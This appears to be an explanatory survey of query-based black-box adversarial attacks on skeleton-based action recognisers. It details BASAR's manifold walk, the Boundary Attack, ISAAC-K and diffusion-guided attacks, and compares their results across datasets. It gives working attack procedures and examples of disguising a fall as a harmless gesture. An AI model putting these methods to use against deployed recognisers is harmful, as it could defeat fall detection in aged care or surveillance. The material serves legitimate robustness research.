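# Query-based black-box attacks on human action recognition

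## What does an action recogniser receive, and what can an attacker learn from its answers?

Human action recognition is the task of naming what a person is doing, such as drinking, falling or shaking hands, from a recording of the movement. The model that assigns the label, called an action recogniser, is now a neural network trained on thousands of labelled examples. Its proposed uses include aged care, video surveillance and human-computer interaction. As with other neural networks, an adversary can cause it to make errors. *Bones of Contention* (Cao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) shows altered recordings in which a recogniser labels a fall or a person sitting on the floor as a harmless gesture, such as putting the palms together. An adversarial motion is one altered so that the recogniser mislabels it but people still see the original action.

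In a query-based black-box attack, the attacker cannot see inside the recogniser and finds an alteration that misleads it by trial and error. The attacker submits a motion, reads the answer, changes the motion and submits it again. Each submission and its answer make one query. There are two main approaches. BASAR, a 2021 method, searches among motions that a human body could make. Other methods use the answers to estimate gradient signs, which indicate whether a small change in some direction raises or lowers the quantity the attacker wants to minimise. How well either approach works depends on what input the recogniser takes and how much information its answers contain.

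### Video and skeleton sequences

A video recogniser takes pixels as input. A common input is a clip of 16 frames, each 112 by 112 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 602,112 numbers in total.

A skeleton recogniser takes a skeleton sequence, which gives the positions of a fixed set of body joints in each frame. Depth cameras such as Microsoft's Kinect supply these positions in three dimensions, and pose-estimation software such as OpenPose computes them in two dimensions from ordinary video. *Disentangling and Unifying Graph Convolutions for Skeleton-Based Action Recognition* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses a typical format of 25 joints, three coordinates per joint and 300 frames, with shorter recordings repeated to reach 300. That is 22,500 numbers for one person, about a twenty-seventh as many as in the small video clip above.

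The gap is wider when both formats describe the same recording. *Spatial Temporal Graph Convolutional Networks for Skeleton-Based Action Recognition* (Yan, Xiong and Lin, 2018) converted ten-second YouTube clips into skeletons. At 340 by 256 pixels and 30 frames a second, each clip contains about 78 million colour values. The skeleton version contains 32,400 values, because each of its 300 frames stores two coordinates and a confidence value for each of 18 joints, with room for two people.

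Skeletons leave out much that is useful for recognition. In 2018 the model of Yan and colleagues labelled 30.7% of these clips correctly from skeletons, against 57.0% for a model using the video frames. They attributed the gap to actions that can only be distinguished by the objects and surroundings. On 30 classes defined mainly by body movement, the skeleton model scored 72.4% and the video model 70.4%. Skeletons also have the advantages of excluding lighting, clothing and background, taking little storage and revealing less about who the person is. Cao and colleagues describe a typical installation in which a local device extracts the skeleton and sends it to a cloud server, which returns the label through an app or programming interface. An attacker who wants to alter joint positions directly therefore has to reach the data after extraction, whereas an attack on video can start earlier,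 with the pixels.

### The recognisers and the datasets

Most of the skeleton recognisers that researchers have attacked are graph networks. These treat joints as nodes and bones as edges, and compute each joint's features from those of its neighbours. ST-GCN (Yan et al., 2018) was the first graph network for this task, and it also connects each joint to the same joint in the next frame. MS-G3D (Liu et al., 2020) adds direct connections between different joints in different frames and trains a second copy of the network on bones instead of joints. CTR-GCN (*Channel-wise Topology Refinement Graph Convolution for Skeleton-Based Action Recognition*, 2021) learns a separate joint graph for each feature channel.

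SGN, introduced in *Semantics-Guided Neural Networks for Efficient Skeleton-Based Human Action Recognition* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2019), takes as input each joint's coordinates along with which joint they belong to and which frame they come from. It needed a model only about a tenth the size of most earlier ones. The newest designs in attack experiments are transformers, networks that compute how much weight each part of the input should carry for the others. Hyperformer and SkateFormer are the two that recur. In tests by Cao and colleagues (2025), SkateFormer correctly classified 92.6% of three-dimensional sequences from the NTU 60 dataset, compared with 89.6% for MS-G3D.

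Five datasets supply nearly all the motions:

| Dataset | Skeleton sequences or clips | Action classes | Where the skeletons come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDM05 | 2,337 | 130 | Motion capture of 5 non-professional actors |
| NTU 60 | 56,578 | 60 | Kinect, 25 joints in 3D, 40 people |
| NTU 120 | 113,945 | 120 | NTU 60 extended to 106 people |
| Kinetics-400 | about 260,000 | 400 | OpenPose on YouTube clips, 18 joints in 2D |
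| NW-UCLA | 1,494 | 10 | Kinect, 20 joints, three viewpoints |

Researchers disagree about which of these datasets make a fair test. Diao, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *BASAR*, ran their viewing experiments only on HDM05, because its recordings are clean enough for a viewer to spot an alteration. Cao and colleagues (2025) left it out because they considered it old, small and prone to motion-capture artefacts. Wang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Robustness of Skeleton-based Action Recognition under Adversarial Attack*, dropped Kinetics-400 because its skeletons are too poor for anyone to judge whether an attack is visible. As a result, most of the early evidence on how often attacks succeed comes from the large datasets, while most of the evidence on whether people notice them comes from HDM05.

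### The attack as an optimisation problem

Write x for the original motion, x′ for the altered one and c(x) for the label that the recogniser assigns to x. In the formulation that Diao and colleagues adapted in 2021 from work on images, the attacker looks for the x′ that solves

minimise L(x, x′)
subject to c(x′) ≠ c(x),

where L is the Euclidean distance between the two motions, taken over all coordinates and frames. This is the untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong label. A targeted attack replaces the condition with c(x′) = t for a wrong label t chosen beforehand. The best solution lies just across the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the predicted label changes.

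For skeletons, Diao and colleagues also required x′ to lie on the motion manifold, the set of motions a human body could make. In BASAR, this means motions that preserve bone lengths and stay within joint limits. Cao and colleagues instead changed how distance is measured, using the largest change to any single coordinate, which they capped at 0.4.

The attacker needs to query the recogniser only to find out whether c(x′) is wrong. Because the attacker has both motions, they can compute the distance between them or check a bone length as often as necessary without a query.

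Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones, and how much harder depends on the pair of labels. Wang and colleagues could change "clapping overhead" to "raising two hands" with hardly a visible change, but changing "running" to "squatting" without anyone noticing was far more difficult. Since experimenters usually draw the target label at random, most targeted trials resemble the running case. The success rate of untargeted attacks is therefore a poor guide to how well a method would produce a particular false label.

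### What the attacker knows, and what a query returns

Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the recogniser. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its architecture and trained parameters, and can compute exactly how each coordinate affects the output without making queries in the ordinary sense. The earliest attack on skeleton recognisers was white-box. *Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* (Liu, Akhtar and Mian, 2019) followed the gradients of ST-GCN in small steps towards a chosen label. Because few operators publish their models, such attacks have since served mostly to probe weaknesses and to supply training examples for defences.

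In a score-based attack, the attacker has no access to the recogniser's parameters but receives its confidence scores. On NTU 60, each query returns 60 scores, one per class. These scores help the attacker even when the label stays the same. If moving the elbow slightly lowers the confidence in "drinking" from 0.93 to 0.91, the attacker knows that the change was in a useful direction. In 2021, Diao and colleagues declined to call this setting truly black-box because the scores are part of the model's inner workings.

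In a hard-label, or decision-based, attack, each query returns only the top label. One label out of 60 carries at most about six bits of information, and an untargeted attacker uses only one bit, whether the label is still correct. Nearly every small change to a confidently recognised motion returns the same label, so the attacker cannot tell which changes bring it closer to being misclassified. Queries near the decision boundary are more useful. An attacker who has one correctly labelled motion and one mislabelled motion can find a point on the boundary between them by repeatedly testing the midpoint, and ten queries narrow its position to about a thousandth of the distance. This search does not show which way to move along the boundary to get closer to the original motion, and hard-label methods use most of their queries to find that direction. BASAR and ISAAC-K (Cao et al., 2025) are both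 hard-label attacks.

With even less access, the attacker has no answers to work with. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the altered motion on their own surrogate model, then tries it on the real recogniser. In a no-box attack, the attacker makes no queries and, in the hard form, also lacks the training data and labels.

The names for these categories are not settled. Wang and colleagues called their 2021 transfer results black-box attacks, while Cao and colleagues call the same setting gray-box. Some attacks also fit more than one category. ISAAC-K uses a surrogate to decide which joints to move and queries the real recogniser for everything else. When an older paper claims black-box success, it is worth checking whether the attacker made any queries during the search.

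### Why skeletons are not small images

A skeleton sequence is easier to attack in one respect, because the attacker has only 22,500 numbers to search instead of 602,112. But changes to a skeleton are harder to hide. Thousands of pixels in an image can each change a little without anyone noticing, whereas a skeleton has fewer than 100 degrees of freedom per frame, as Wang and colleagues point out, and each one helps position a visible part of the body.

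The joint coordinates are not independent either. Moving a shoulder, for example, also moves the elbow and the hand. Liu and colleagues listed the restrictions in their 2019 attack on ST-GCN: joints cannot appear or vanish, bones cannot change length arbitrarily, and a joint in one frame must connect to the same joint in the next.

Altering a motion raises a difficulty that altering a still image does not, because viewers are good at noticing when a movement goes wrong, and they notice changes in acceleration more than changes in position. Suppose a wrist jumps one centimetre out of place for a single frame in a recording at 30 frames a second. Its acceleration in that frame changes by 18 metres per second squared, nearly twice the acceleration of gravity, and the viewer sees a twitch. If the wrist is shifted by the same amount in all 300 frames, its acceleration does not change, but the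 Euclidean distance L is about 17 times larger. A small L therefore does not guarantee that a motion looks right, so Wang and colleagues designed their 2021 attack to minimise a quantity that gave position a weight of 0.6 and acceleration a weight of 0.4. They also tried velocity and higher derivatives, which added little or made the problem harder to solve.

Diao and colleagues concluded that an attacker should move all joints and frames together, because changes confined to a few joints or frames break the dynamics. ISAAC-K's success in 2025 with changes to selected joints is only weak evidence against this, because it moves 18 of the 25 joints on three-dimensional data, moves the same ones in every frame, and corrects abrupt differences between neighbouring frames. The 2019 attack of Liu and colleagues is a better counterexample, because it could confine its changes to a region such as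 the legs. A viewer watching somebody drink pays little attention to the knees, so a fairly large change there can leave the apparent action intact.

### The measures

Attack success rate is the share of attacked motions that end up mislabelled within the stated limits, and it means little without them. BASAR starts from a motion that already has a wrong label and accepts only steps that keep it wrong, so the 100% success rate that Diao and colleagues reported for it in 2021 follows almost entirely from its design. The distance between the result and the original motion can still vary. In 2025 Cao and colleagues adapted BASAR to their own distance measure, capped that distance at 0.4 and limited the attack to 2,000 queries per motion. Its success rate then fell below 100% on most recognisers.

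The average query count in the same 2025 experiments includes only successful attacks, which makes a method that often fails look more efficient than it is. If an attack succeeds on six motions out of ten with 50 queries each and uses up the budget of 2,000 on each of the other four, its reported average is 50. But the attacker has made 8,300 queries in total, or nearly 1,400 for every success.

The remaining measures describe how much the motion has changed. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Human Activity Recognition via Black-box Attack*, define joint position deviation and acceleration deviation as

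l = (1 / nN) Σ ‖x − x′‖
Δa = (1 / nON) Σ ‖ẍ − ẍ′‖

where the sums run over N adversarial motions, n is the number of frames, O is the number of joints and the two dots stand for acceleration. Lower is better for both. A companion measure applies the acceleration formula to joint angles. Because the position formula takes the length of the whole difference before dividing by the number of frames, l is not an average distance per joint. Cao and colleagues replaced it with the change in each joint's distance from the centre of the body, so that sliding the whole skeleton sideways counts for nothing.

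Bone-length deviation, ΔB/B, is the average change in the length of a bone as a percentage of its original length. The printed formula has no absolute-value signs, but lengthening and shortening must both count as positive, because the averages above 100% that Diao and colleagues report for an attack designed for images would otherwise be impossible. Kinect's tracking errors make bones vary in length from frame to frame even in unaltered recordings, so lengths have to be compared frame by frame.

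The share of on-manifold motions is the percentage of adversarial motions in which every frame respects the bone lengths and joint limits. The measure is strict, since one bad frame in 300 disqualifies a motion, and it cannot be used on Kinetics-400, which is missing too many joints. It shows whether a motion is plausible, not how close it is to the original. In 2021, 60.52% of BASAR's results against SGN on HDM05 were on-manifold, but Diao and colleagues observed that these motions differed visibly from the originals when viewed side by side.

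The distance figures in these papers can rank methods only within a single set of experiments. For BASAR against ST-GCN on NTU 60, Diao and colleagues report an acceleration deviation of 0.02 in their 2022 article, while Cao and colleagues report 3.14 for their adapted version in 2025. The two papers use nearly the same formula, but their attacks minimise different distances and their coordinates may also be scaled differently.

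## How does an attack search among natural motions?

BASAR's search comes from work on still images. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which they presented as the first hard-label attack to work on large image classifiers. Most earlier attacks started from the original image and added changes until the label flipped. The Boundary Attack starts from an image that already has a wrong label, however different it looks, and moves it towards the original while keeping the label wrong.

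### The Boundary Attack

An untargeted attack starts from noise, an image in which every pixel has a random value between 0 and 255. If the classifier gives this image the same label as the original, the attacker draws new values. A targeted attack starts from an image that the classifier already gives the target label. For example, to make a picture of a cat that the classifier labels as a Dalmatian, the attacker starts from a photograph of a Dalmatian.

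In each round, the attacker then makes a sideways move and a move inwards. For the sideways move, the attacker adds random noise, scaled to a fraction δ of the current distance from the original, and adjusts the result to keep that distance unchanged. The attacker uses one query to check whether the label is still wrong. If it is, the attacker moves the image a fraction ε of the way towards the original and makes another query. The attacker discards any move that brings back the correct label.

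If the image only moved inwards, it would follow one straight line and stop at the nearest boundary point on that line. The sideways moves let the attacker try other lines, some of which cross the boundary closer to the original.

The attacker also uses the labels to decide how large the moves should be. A smooth boundary is nearly flat at small scales, so about half of all small sideways moves from a point on it end on the wrong-label side. If far fewer than half succeed, the moves are so large that the boundary's curvature matters, and the attacker reduces δ. If half or more succeed, the attacker increases it. The attacker adjusts ε by a similar rule, and ε has to shrink as the image approaches the original. The search has converged when ε is practically zero.

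In 2017 the Boundary Attack produced changes about as small as those of white-box attacks, which follow the classifier's gradients. On the image classifier ResNet-50, its median squared change per pixel value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for the Carlini and Wagner attack and 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool. But it used an average of 1.2 million queries per image, while DeepFool needed about 7 predictions and 37 gradient computations. Most of the Boundary Attack's queries go into the last refinements. In the Dalmatian example, people could see only a cat after about 10,000 queries. The result also depends partly on luck. When Brendel and colleagues attacked one image ten times, the runs ended at two different solutions, about equally far from the original.

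An attacker can treat a skeleton sequence as an image with one row per frame. Diao and colleagues tried this in 2022 with the Boundary Attack, which caused a misclassification every time but badly distorted the skeletons. In untargeted attacks on NTU 60, bone lengths were off by an average of 235% against ST-GCN and 912% against MS-G3D, and the figure no longer looked like a body.

### How BASAR moves

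BASAR, which Diao and colleagues designed in 2021, keeps the Boundary Attack's two moves and adds a repair step that returns the motion to the motion manifold. They call this procedure guided manifold walk. Below, x is the original motion, x′ is the current motion, which the recogniser always mislabels, and y is a trial motion that the recogniser has not yet labelled.

The walk starts from a real recording instead of noise. The attacker picks a motion at random from those with any other label for an untargeted attack, or from those with the chosen label for a targeted attack. The attacker therefore needs at least one such recording.

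The inward move, which Diao and colleagues call aimed probing, is

y = x′ + β(x − x′).

β is the share of the remaining distance to the original that the move covers. It starts at 0.95, so the first trial motion is 95% of the way from the starting recording to the original, and the recogniser will usually label it correctly. The attacker then lowers β and tries again from the same x′ until the label is wrong. After a success, the trial motion y becomes the new x′, and the attacker raises β for the next round.

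The sideways move is random exploration:

d = (x − x′) / ‖x − x′‖
R = λ ‖x − x′‖ r / ‖r‖
Δ = R − (Rᵀd) d
y = x′ + WΔ

The unit vector d points from the current motion to the original. The vector r contains independent draws from a normal distribution, one per coordinate, and R is r rescaled so that its length is a fraction λ of the remaining distance. Subtracting (Rᵀd)d removes the part of R that points towards or away from the original, leaving a step at right angles to d. This changes R little, because with 22,500 coordinates a random direction is already almost at right angles to d, and the part removed is typically about 1/150 of the step. BASAR omits the Boundary Attack's adjustment that keeps the distance constant, so each exploration takes the motion slightly further from the original, by about half a percent at λ = 0.1.

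W is a diagonal matrix of joint weights. Diao and colleagues set the weights of the spinal joints to 0 and all others to 1, because they had found that changes to the spine are easy to see and do little to alter the label. Aimed probing does not use these weights, so between repairs each spinal joint moves in a straight line from its position in the starting recording towards its position in the original, while the limbs take a random path.

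BASAR tests five exploration steps at a time. If fewer than 40% of them (zero or one) keep the wrong label, λ falls by 10%. If more than 60% (four or five) do, λ rises by 10%. Otherwise, it stays the same. λ starts at 0.2 for SGN and at 0.1 for ST-GCN and MS-G3D. Near the original motion, a cap keeps λ from growing so large that the search never converges.

The five trials also give an untargeted attacker a choice of wrong labels. Suppose the classifier labels two of them "hand waving", one "clapping" and two correctly. BASAR takes one "hand waving" motion and the "clapping" motion, probes towards the original from each, and keeps whichever ends up closer. The Boundary Attack follows only one candidate. A targeted attack accepts only one wrong label, so BASAR picks one of the successful trials at random.

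Untargeted walks tend to end in the same few classes wherever they begin. On NTU 60, many motions ended up as "use a fan" in attacks on ST-GCN and MS-G3D, but as "hopping" in attacks on SGN. Diao and colleagues speculate that these classes share boundaries with many others, so the shortest way out of the correct class often leads to one of them. The difference between recognisers suggests that the pattern depends at least partly on the model, not only on how similar the actions are.

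A run ends when the distance to the original falls below a set threshold (0.1 for untargeted attacks on HDM05 and NTU 60), when λ drops below 10⁻¹⁰, or when the run reaches its iteration limit. Diao and colleagues allowed 500 iterations for untargeted attacks on HDM05 and 2,000 on NTU 60. Each iteration takes at least six queries, five to explore and one to probe, so a full 500-iteration run takes at least 3,000. Each reduction cuts λ by 10%, so it takes nearly 200 reductions, and almost 1,000 queries, for λ to fall from 0.1 to 10⁻¹⁰.

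### A walk in two dimensions

The moves are easier to follow with two coordinates, u and v, instead of 22,500. Suppose the original is at (0, 0) and the recogniser gives the wrong label wherever u + v is at least 2. The decision boundary is a straight line, and its closest point to the original is (1, 1), at a distance of 1.41. The attacker doesn't know where the boundary is; it starts at (3, 0) and sees only the recogniser's labels.

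| Query | Move | Point tested | u + v | Label | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check the start | (3, 0) | 3 | Wrong: keep | 3.00 |
| 2 | Probe, β = 1/3 | (2, 0) | 2 | Wrong: keep | 2.00 |
| 3 | Explore downwards, λ = 1/4 | (2, −0.5) | 1.5 | Correct: discard | 2.06 |
| 4 | Explore upwards, λ = 1/4 | (2, 0.5) | 2.5 | Wrong: keep | 2.06 |
| 5 | Probe, β = 1/5 | (1.6, 0.4) | 2 | Wrong: keep | 1.65 |

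After query 2 the point lies on the boundary at (2, 0), and any further probe towards the original at (0, 0) would bring back the correct label. The attack therefore explores by stepping at right angles to the direction of the original. Since the original lies directly to the left, the step goes either up or down, and one of the two succeeds, consistent with the 50% rule for a flat boundary. The upward step moves the point slightly farther from the original but also into the wrong-label region, which leaves room for another probe.

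In another round of the same kind, the attack explores to (1.5, 0.8) and probes to about (1.30, 0.70), which reduces the distance to 1.48. Progress stops at (1, 1). There the direction to the original is at right angles to the boundary, so exploration only moves along the boundary and every probe fails.

The example is easier than a real attack in two ways. First, its values of β land exactly on the boundary, whereas an attacker who began with β = 0.95 would first test (0.15, 0), get the correct label and have to work back. Second, it has only one sideways line to explore, whereas a skeleton sequence with 22,500 coordinates has 22,499 independent sideways directions, and a random step usually moves only slightly in the useful ones.

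### Returning the motion to the manifold

Both moves distort the skeleton. Exploration shifts every coordinate independently, so a wrist can drift away from its elbow. Probing blends two motions joint by joint, and a blend of two possible poses may be impossible. If a 60-centimetre arm hangs straight down in one motion and points sideways in the other, the halfway blend has an arm about 42 centimetres long.

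BASAR repairs this by manifold projection, which replaces the current motion x′ with a motion p that solves

minimise L(x′, p) + w L(ẍ, p̈)
subject to Bᵢ(p) = Bᵢ(x) for every bone i,
θⱼᵐⁱⁿ ≤ θⱼ(p) ≤ θⱼᵐᵃˣ for every joint angle j,
and c(p) ≠ c(x), or c(p) = t in a targeted attack.

L is again the Euclidean distance, B is a bone length, θ is a joint angle and two dots stand for acceleration. The minimisation aims to keep positions close to the damaged motion x′, which has the wrong label, and to match accelerations to those of the original x. The weight w sets the balance between these two aims. In Kinect recordings, where bone lengths vary, p has to reproduce the length in each frame.

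This problem is hard to solve with joint positions as the unknowns. A skeleton with 25 joints has 24 bones, so a sequence of 300 frames has 7,200 bone-length conditions. Each condition is a nonlinear equation in the coordinates of two joints, and most joints belong to more than one bone.

Diao and colleagues therefore switch to joint angles. Inverse kinematics, a standard technique in animation and robotics, finds the angles that bring a skeleton with given bone lengths as close as possible to given joint positions. Because the lengths are fixed beforehand, all 7,200 conditions hold automatically. The joint limits become simple bounds on single numbers. What remains is to find angles φ that

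minimise L(θ′, φ) + w L(θ̈, φ̈)
subject to θⱼᵐⁱⁿ ≤ φⱼ ≤ θⱼᵐᵃˣ,

where θ′ are the angles of the damaged motion and θ those of the original. Forward kinematics then turns the solution back into joint positions, starting at the root of the skeleton and adding one bone after another.

For the bounds, Diao and colleagues use a primal-dual interior-point method. Methods of this type replace each bound with a penalty that grows without limit as an angle approaches it. With f(φ) for the quantity above, the problem becomes

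minimise f(φ) − Σ νⱼ [ln(φⱼ − θⱼᵐⁱⁿ) + ln(θⱼᵐᵃˣ − φⱼ)].

As an angle nears a limit, one of the logarithms falls towards minus infinity and the penalty becomes enormous, which keeps the solution within the limits. Reducing the factors νⱼ step by step lets an angle get as close to a limit as it needs to. The plus sign before the penalty in the 2022 article is probably a misprint, because it would pull angles towards their limits.

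This last problem omits the label condition because the solver needs derivatives, and a recogniser that returns only a label provides none. The attacker therefore has to query the recogniser once afterwards to check whether the repaired motion is still misclassified.

To illustrate the repair on one bone, suppose a forearm is 25 centimetres long in the original motion. The elbow is at (0, 0), and during exploration the wrist has drifted to (24, 18), which is 30 centimetres away. Inverse kinematics finds the forearm's angle, 36.9 degrees above the horizontal, and forward kinematics places the wrist 25 centimetres from the elbow at that angle, at (20, 15). If the joint could turn only to 30 degrees, the wrist would end up at about (21.7, 12.5). In a full motion, the acceleration term would also adjust the angle to fit the frames before and after, and the hand would move with the wrist.

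Because the solver is slow, Diao and colleagues ran it only once every 100 iterations on HDM05 and once every 250 on NTU 60. A full untargeted run so includes about five projections on HDM05 and eight on NTU 60, and the current motion is off the manifold for most of the walk.

Projection can be used without the rest of BASAR. In 2022 Diao and colleagues added it to RayS, an image attack from 2020 that searches over signs, and used the combination against ST-GCN on HDM05. The share of on-manifold motions rose from 27.2% to 56.7%.

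### When the repair brings back the correct label

Shortening the forearm may undo the attack. The damaged motion had a wrong label and lay close to the boundary, and the repair can easily push it back across. BASAR then uses aimed probing again, with the repaired motion p as the destination in place of the original:

y = x′ + β₂(p − x′).

The step size β₂ starts at 0.95 and shrinks after every correct label, so the trial motion moves back from p towards x′ until the label is wrong again. Each attempt uses one query. If β₂ falls below 10⁻¹⁰, BASAR abandons the repair and leaves x′ unchanged.

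In the forearm example, suppose the recogniser labels the motion correctly when the wrist is at (20, 15) but wrongly when it is halfway back, at (22, 16.5). BASAR accepts the halfway position, where the forearm is 10% too long, at 27.5 centimetres. The attack therefore aims for correct bone lengths but gives them up whenever they conflict with the wrong label. If BASAR often moves back like this, that would explain why only 0.13% of its untargeted results against MS-G3D on HDM05 were on-manifold in 2022, compared with 99.55% against ST-GCN, even though bone lengths in the MS-G3D results were off by an average of just 1.78%.

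Cao and colleagues reported in 2025 that BASAR's search often gets stuck on these constraints and fails to converge. Their attack, ISAAC-K, uses a much simpler repair that needs no angles or solver. It starts at the central joint of the skeleton and works outwards. Wherever a bone is more than 10% longer or shorter than in the original, it moves the outer joint along the direction of the bone until the length is back within 10%. For the stretched forearm, this shortens the bone to 27.5 centimetres and puts the wrist at (22, 16.5), the same position as BASAR's halfway retreat.

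ISAAC-K also repairs every trial motion before submitting it, so each label it receives is for a repaired motion. There is no later repair that could undo a success. But the method allows small errors in bone length and has no joint limits, so it does not prevent a knee from bending forwards.

### What the rules leave out

Diao and colleagues defined BASAR's manifold as a set of written rules. They decided against learning it from recordings because the attacker would first have to train a separate model. Written rules need no training data, and anyone can check whether a motion obeys them.

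These rules also describe poses better than movement. Because they apply to each frame separately, a sequence that jumped between unrelated but possible poses would satisfy them. Only the acceleration term penalizes such jumps, and it is a preference that the solver weighs against closeness to x′. No rule covers balance or contact with the ground, so a foot that should be planted can slide across the floor.

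Converting a motion to joint angles requires a complete skeleton, which Kinetics-400, UAV-Human (drone recordings) and Skeletics-152 (online videos) don't provide. On these datasets, Diao and colleagues could attack only the joint positions, and changing those doesn't automatically preserve bone lengths. Against ST-GCN on Kinetics-400 in 2022, projection reduced the average bone-length error from 3.53% to 2.54%, whereas on HDM05 it had removed almost all of the error.

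For video, no comparable short list of conditions on pixel values separates possible clips from impossible ones. Diao and colleagues suggested training a model on a large collection of videos and using that model for the projection.

*Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model as a learned description of natural skeleton motion. The model is a network that learns to produce realistic motions by removing noise, guided by an action label. In each round, the attacker adds noise to both the original and the current motion and has the model remove a little of it, using the true label for the original and a randomly chosen wrong label for the current motion. The attacker uses the difference between the two results to change the current motion. The recogniser then labels the changed motion,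 and the attack stops at the first wrong label.

This search starts from the original motion and does not follow the boundary. The attacker uses the recogniser's answers only to decide when to stop, not to choose a direction. With up to 2,000 rounds per motion, Chang and colleagues obtained a wrong label for every motion they attacked in 100STYLE, a motion-capture dataset of walking styles and similar movements, but they set no fixed limit on the distance from the original.

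The attacker also needs labelled recordings of the actions in question to train the learned model. The model makes natural motions likely but doesn't enforce any particular rule. On 100STYLE, the average variation in bone length between frames was 3.06 for the attack using the learned model and 3.96 for Wang and colleagues' 2021 attack, on the measure used by Chang and colleagues. A completed BASAR projection on the same clean skeletons would keep every bone at its original length.

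## Do the altered motions look natural?

The 100% success rate that Diao and colleagues reported for BASAR is a poor measure of the attack, because the search starts from a mislabelled motion and would have the same success rate if it changed nothing. Better measures are the quality of the final motion and the number of queries used to produce it.

### How many results obey the rules

Diao and colleagues claimed in 2021 that on-manifold adversarial motions are "rather common", contrary to a widespread belief that adversarial examples lie outside the manifold, the set of natural inputs. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018), Stutz, Hein and Schiele had already used an approximation of the manifold to compute on-manifold adversarial examples for still images such as handwritten digits.

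For skeletons, the share of altered motions that are on-manifold ranges from almost none to almost all. The table gives figures from Diao and colleagues. The rows for CTR-GCN and for FR-HEAD, a graph network from 2023, come from the 2024 journal version of their 2022 article. The journal version gives no results for targeted attacks on either model.

| Dataset | Recogniser | Untargeted, no projection | Untargeted, with projection | Targeted, with projection |
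|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDM05 | ST-GCN | 0.00% | 99.55% | 56.98% |
| HDM05 | MS-G3D | 0.00% | 0.13% | 1.64% |
| HDM05 | SGN | 0.00% | 60.52% | 20.96% |
| HDM05 | CTR-GCN | 1.4% | 45.0% | – |
| HDM05 | FR-HEAD | 5.9% | 93.2% | – |
| NTU 60 | ST-GCN | 1.82% | 4.68% | 0.63% |
| NTU 60 | MS-G3D | 0.57% | 0.86% | 0.00% |
| NTU 60 | SGN | 4.55% | 28.95% | 2.63% |
| NTU 60 | CTR-GCN | 0.8% | 2.2% | – |
| NTU 60 | FR-HEAD | 7.9% | 10.8% | – |

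Untargeted attacks that end on the manifold can fairly be called "rather common" on HDM05 for four of the five recognisers. The exception is MS-G3D, where the rate is 0.13%, or one of about 700 motions. On NTU 60, the rate exceeds 11% only for SGN, and targeted attacks almost never end on the manifold.

A low share does not prove that on-manifold motions are rare, because BASAR may have failed to find them. Against SGN on NTU 60, the image attack RayS combined with BASAR's projection produced 99.3% on-manifold motions in 2022, compared with 28.95% for BASAR itself. Against MS-G3D, neither method exceeded 4% on either dataset. Tracking errors may also lower the NTU 60 figures, since Kinect recordings can contain impossible poses even before an attack alters them. Diao and colleagues do not report the on-manifold share for the unaltered recordings, which would have shown how much these errors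 matter.

The share of on-manifold results is also a poor guide to how distorted the motions are. When RayS attacked MS-G3D on HDM05 without projection, bone lengths were off by only 0.11% on average, yet none of the results counted as on-manifold. Against SGN on NTU 60, the average error was about three times as large, at 0.32%, yet 95.9% of the results counted. A few badly stretched skeletons could explain the higher average on NTU 60. The HDM05 result suggests that tiny bone-length errors, or slight violations of the joint limits, are enough to disqualify a motion.

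### What projection contributes

On HDM05, Diao and colleagues found in 2021 that projection made bone lengths more consistent but moved the skeletons further from the originals. Against SGN, it cut the average bone-length error from 39.64% to 9.60% but raised position deviation from 7.93 to 11.53. Against ST-GCN, the error fell from 0.66% to 0.00% and position deviation rose from 0.10 to 0.13. The clearest benefit was smoother joint rotation, with the deviation in angular acceleration falling from 0.34 to 0.11 against ST-GCN. On NTU 60, bone-length error and position deviation both fell for all three recognisers.

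Projection barely reduced the bone-length error for MS-G3D on HDM05, from 1.81% to 1.78%. Targeted attacks on the noisy Kinetics-400 data still had large bone-length errors with projection, averaging 29.10% against ST-GCN and 68.45% against SGN.

Diao and colleagues compared BASAR with the Boundary Attack to show why the manifold matters. These are their 2021 bone-length errors for untargeted attacks on NTU 60:

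| Recogniser | Boundary Attack | BASAR, no projection | BASAR, with projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-GCN | 235.10% | 5.57% | 4.82% |
| MS-G3D | 911.7% | 10.02% | 8.14% |
| SGN | 125.57% | 28.00% | 11.11% |

They attributed the Boundary Attack's poor results to its disregard for the manifold, but BASAR without projection disregards it too and has far smaller errors. Much of the difference probably comes from the starting point, which is random noise in the original untargeted Boundary Attack but a real recording in BASAR. A targeted Boundary Attack also starts from a real example, and its bone-length error against MS-G3D was 25.72%, compared with 911.7% for the untargeted version. In that targeted test, its average position deviation was also smaller than BASAR's, at 0.27 against 0.36.

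The RayS experiment isolates the effect of projection better, because the two versions differ only in whether they use it. Diao and colleagues gave both versions the same number of queries as BASAR and counted an attack as successful only if no coordinate moved by more than 0.5 on HDM05 or 0.05 on NTU 60. The largest gain came against SGN on HDM05, where projection raised the success rate from 73.1% to 96.0% and the on-manifold share from 60.8% to 94.0%. Against MS-G3D on the same dataset, the on-manifold share rose only from 0% to 3.1%. RayS failed in targeted attacks with or without projection.

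### Which recognisers are harder to fool

BASAR had to change motions far more to mislead SGN than to mislead the graph networks. On HDM05, the position deviation for untargeted attacks was 11.53 for SGN, 0.76 for MS-G3D and 0.13 for ST-GCN. In 2021 Diao and colleagues offered an explanation based on each model's input. ST-GCN has to learn features from raw joint positions. MS-G3D also uses bones, which describe how joints move relative to each other, and an attacker has to disturb that relative movement. SGN's input identifies the joint each coordinate belongs to, which lets the model learn how a wrist or a knee typically moves in each action. A small displacement may therefore not take the wrist outside its usual pattern.

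They presented this as speculation, and the evidence from other attacks is mixed. SGN was also the most robust model against the white-box attack that Wang and colleagues designed in 2021, which supports the idea. After 200 steps of that attack on HDM05, SGN still labelled 22.56% of motions correctly, compared with 1.47% for MS-G3D and 0.58% for ST-GCN. But when Wang and colleagues used 2s-AGCN, another graph network, to compute altered NTU 60 motions and then tested them on other models, 97.75% misled SGN and only 3.08% misled MS-G3D.

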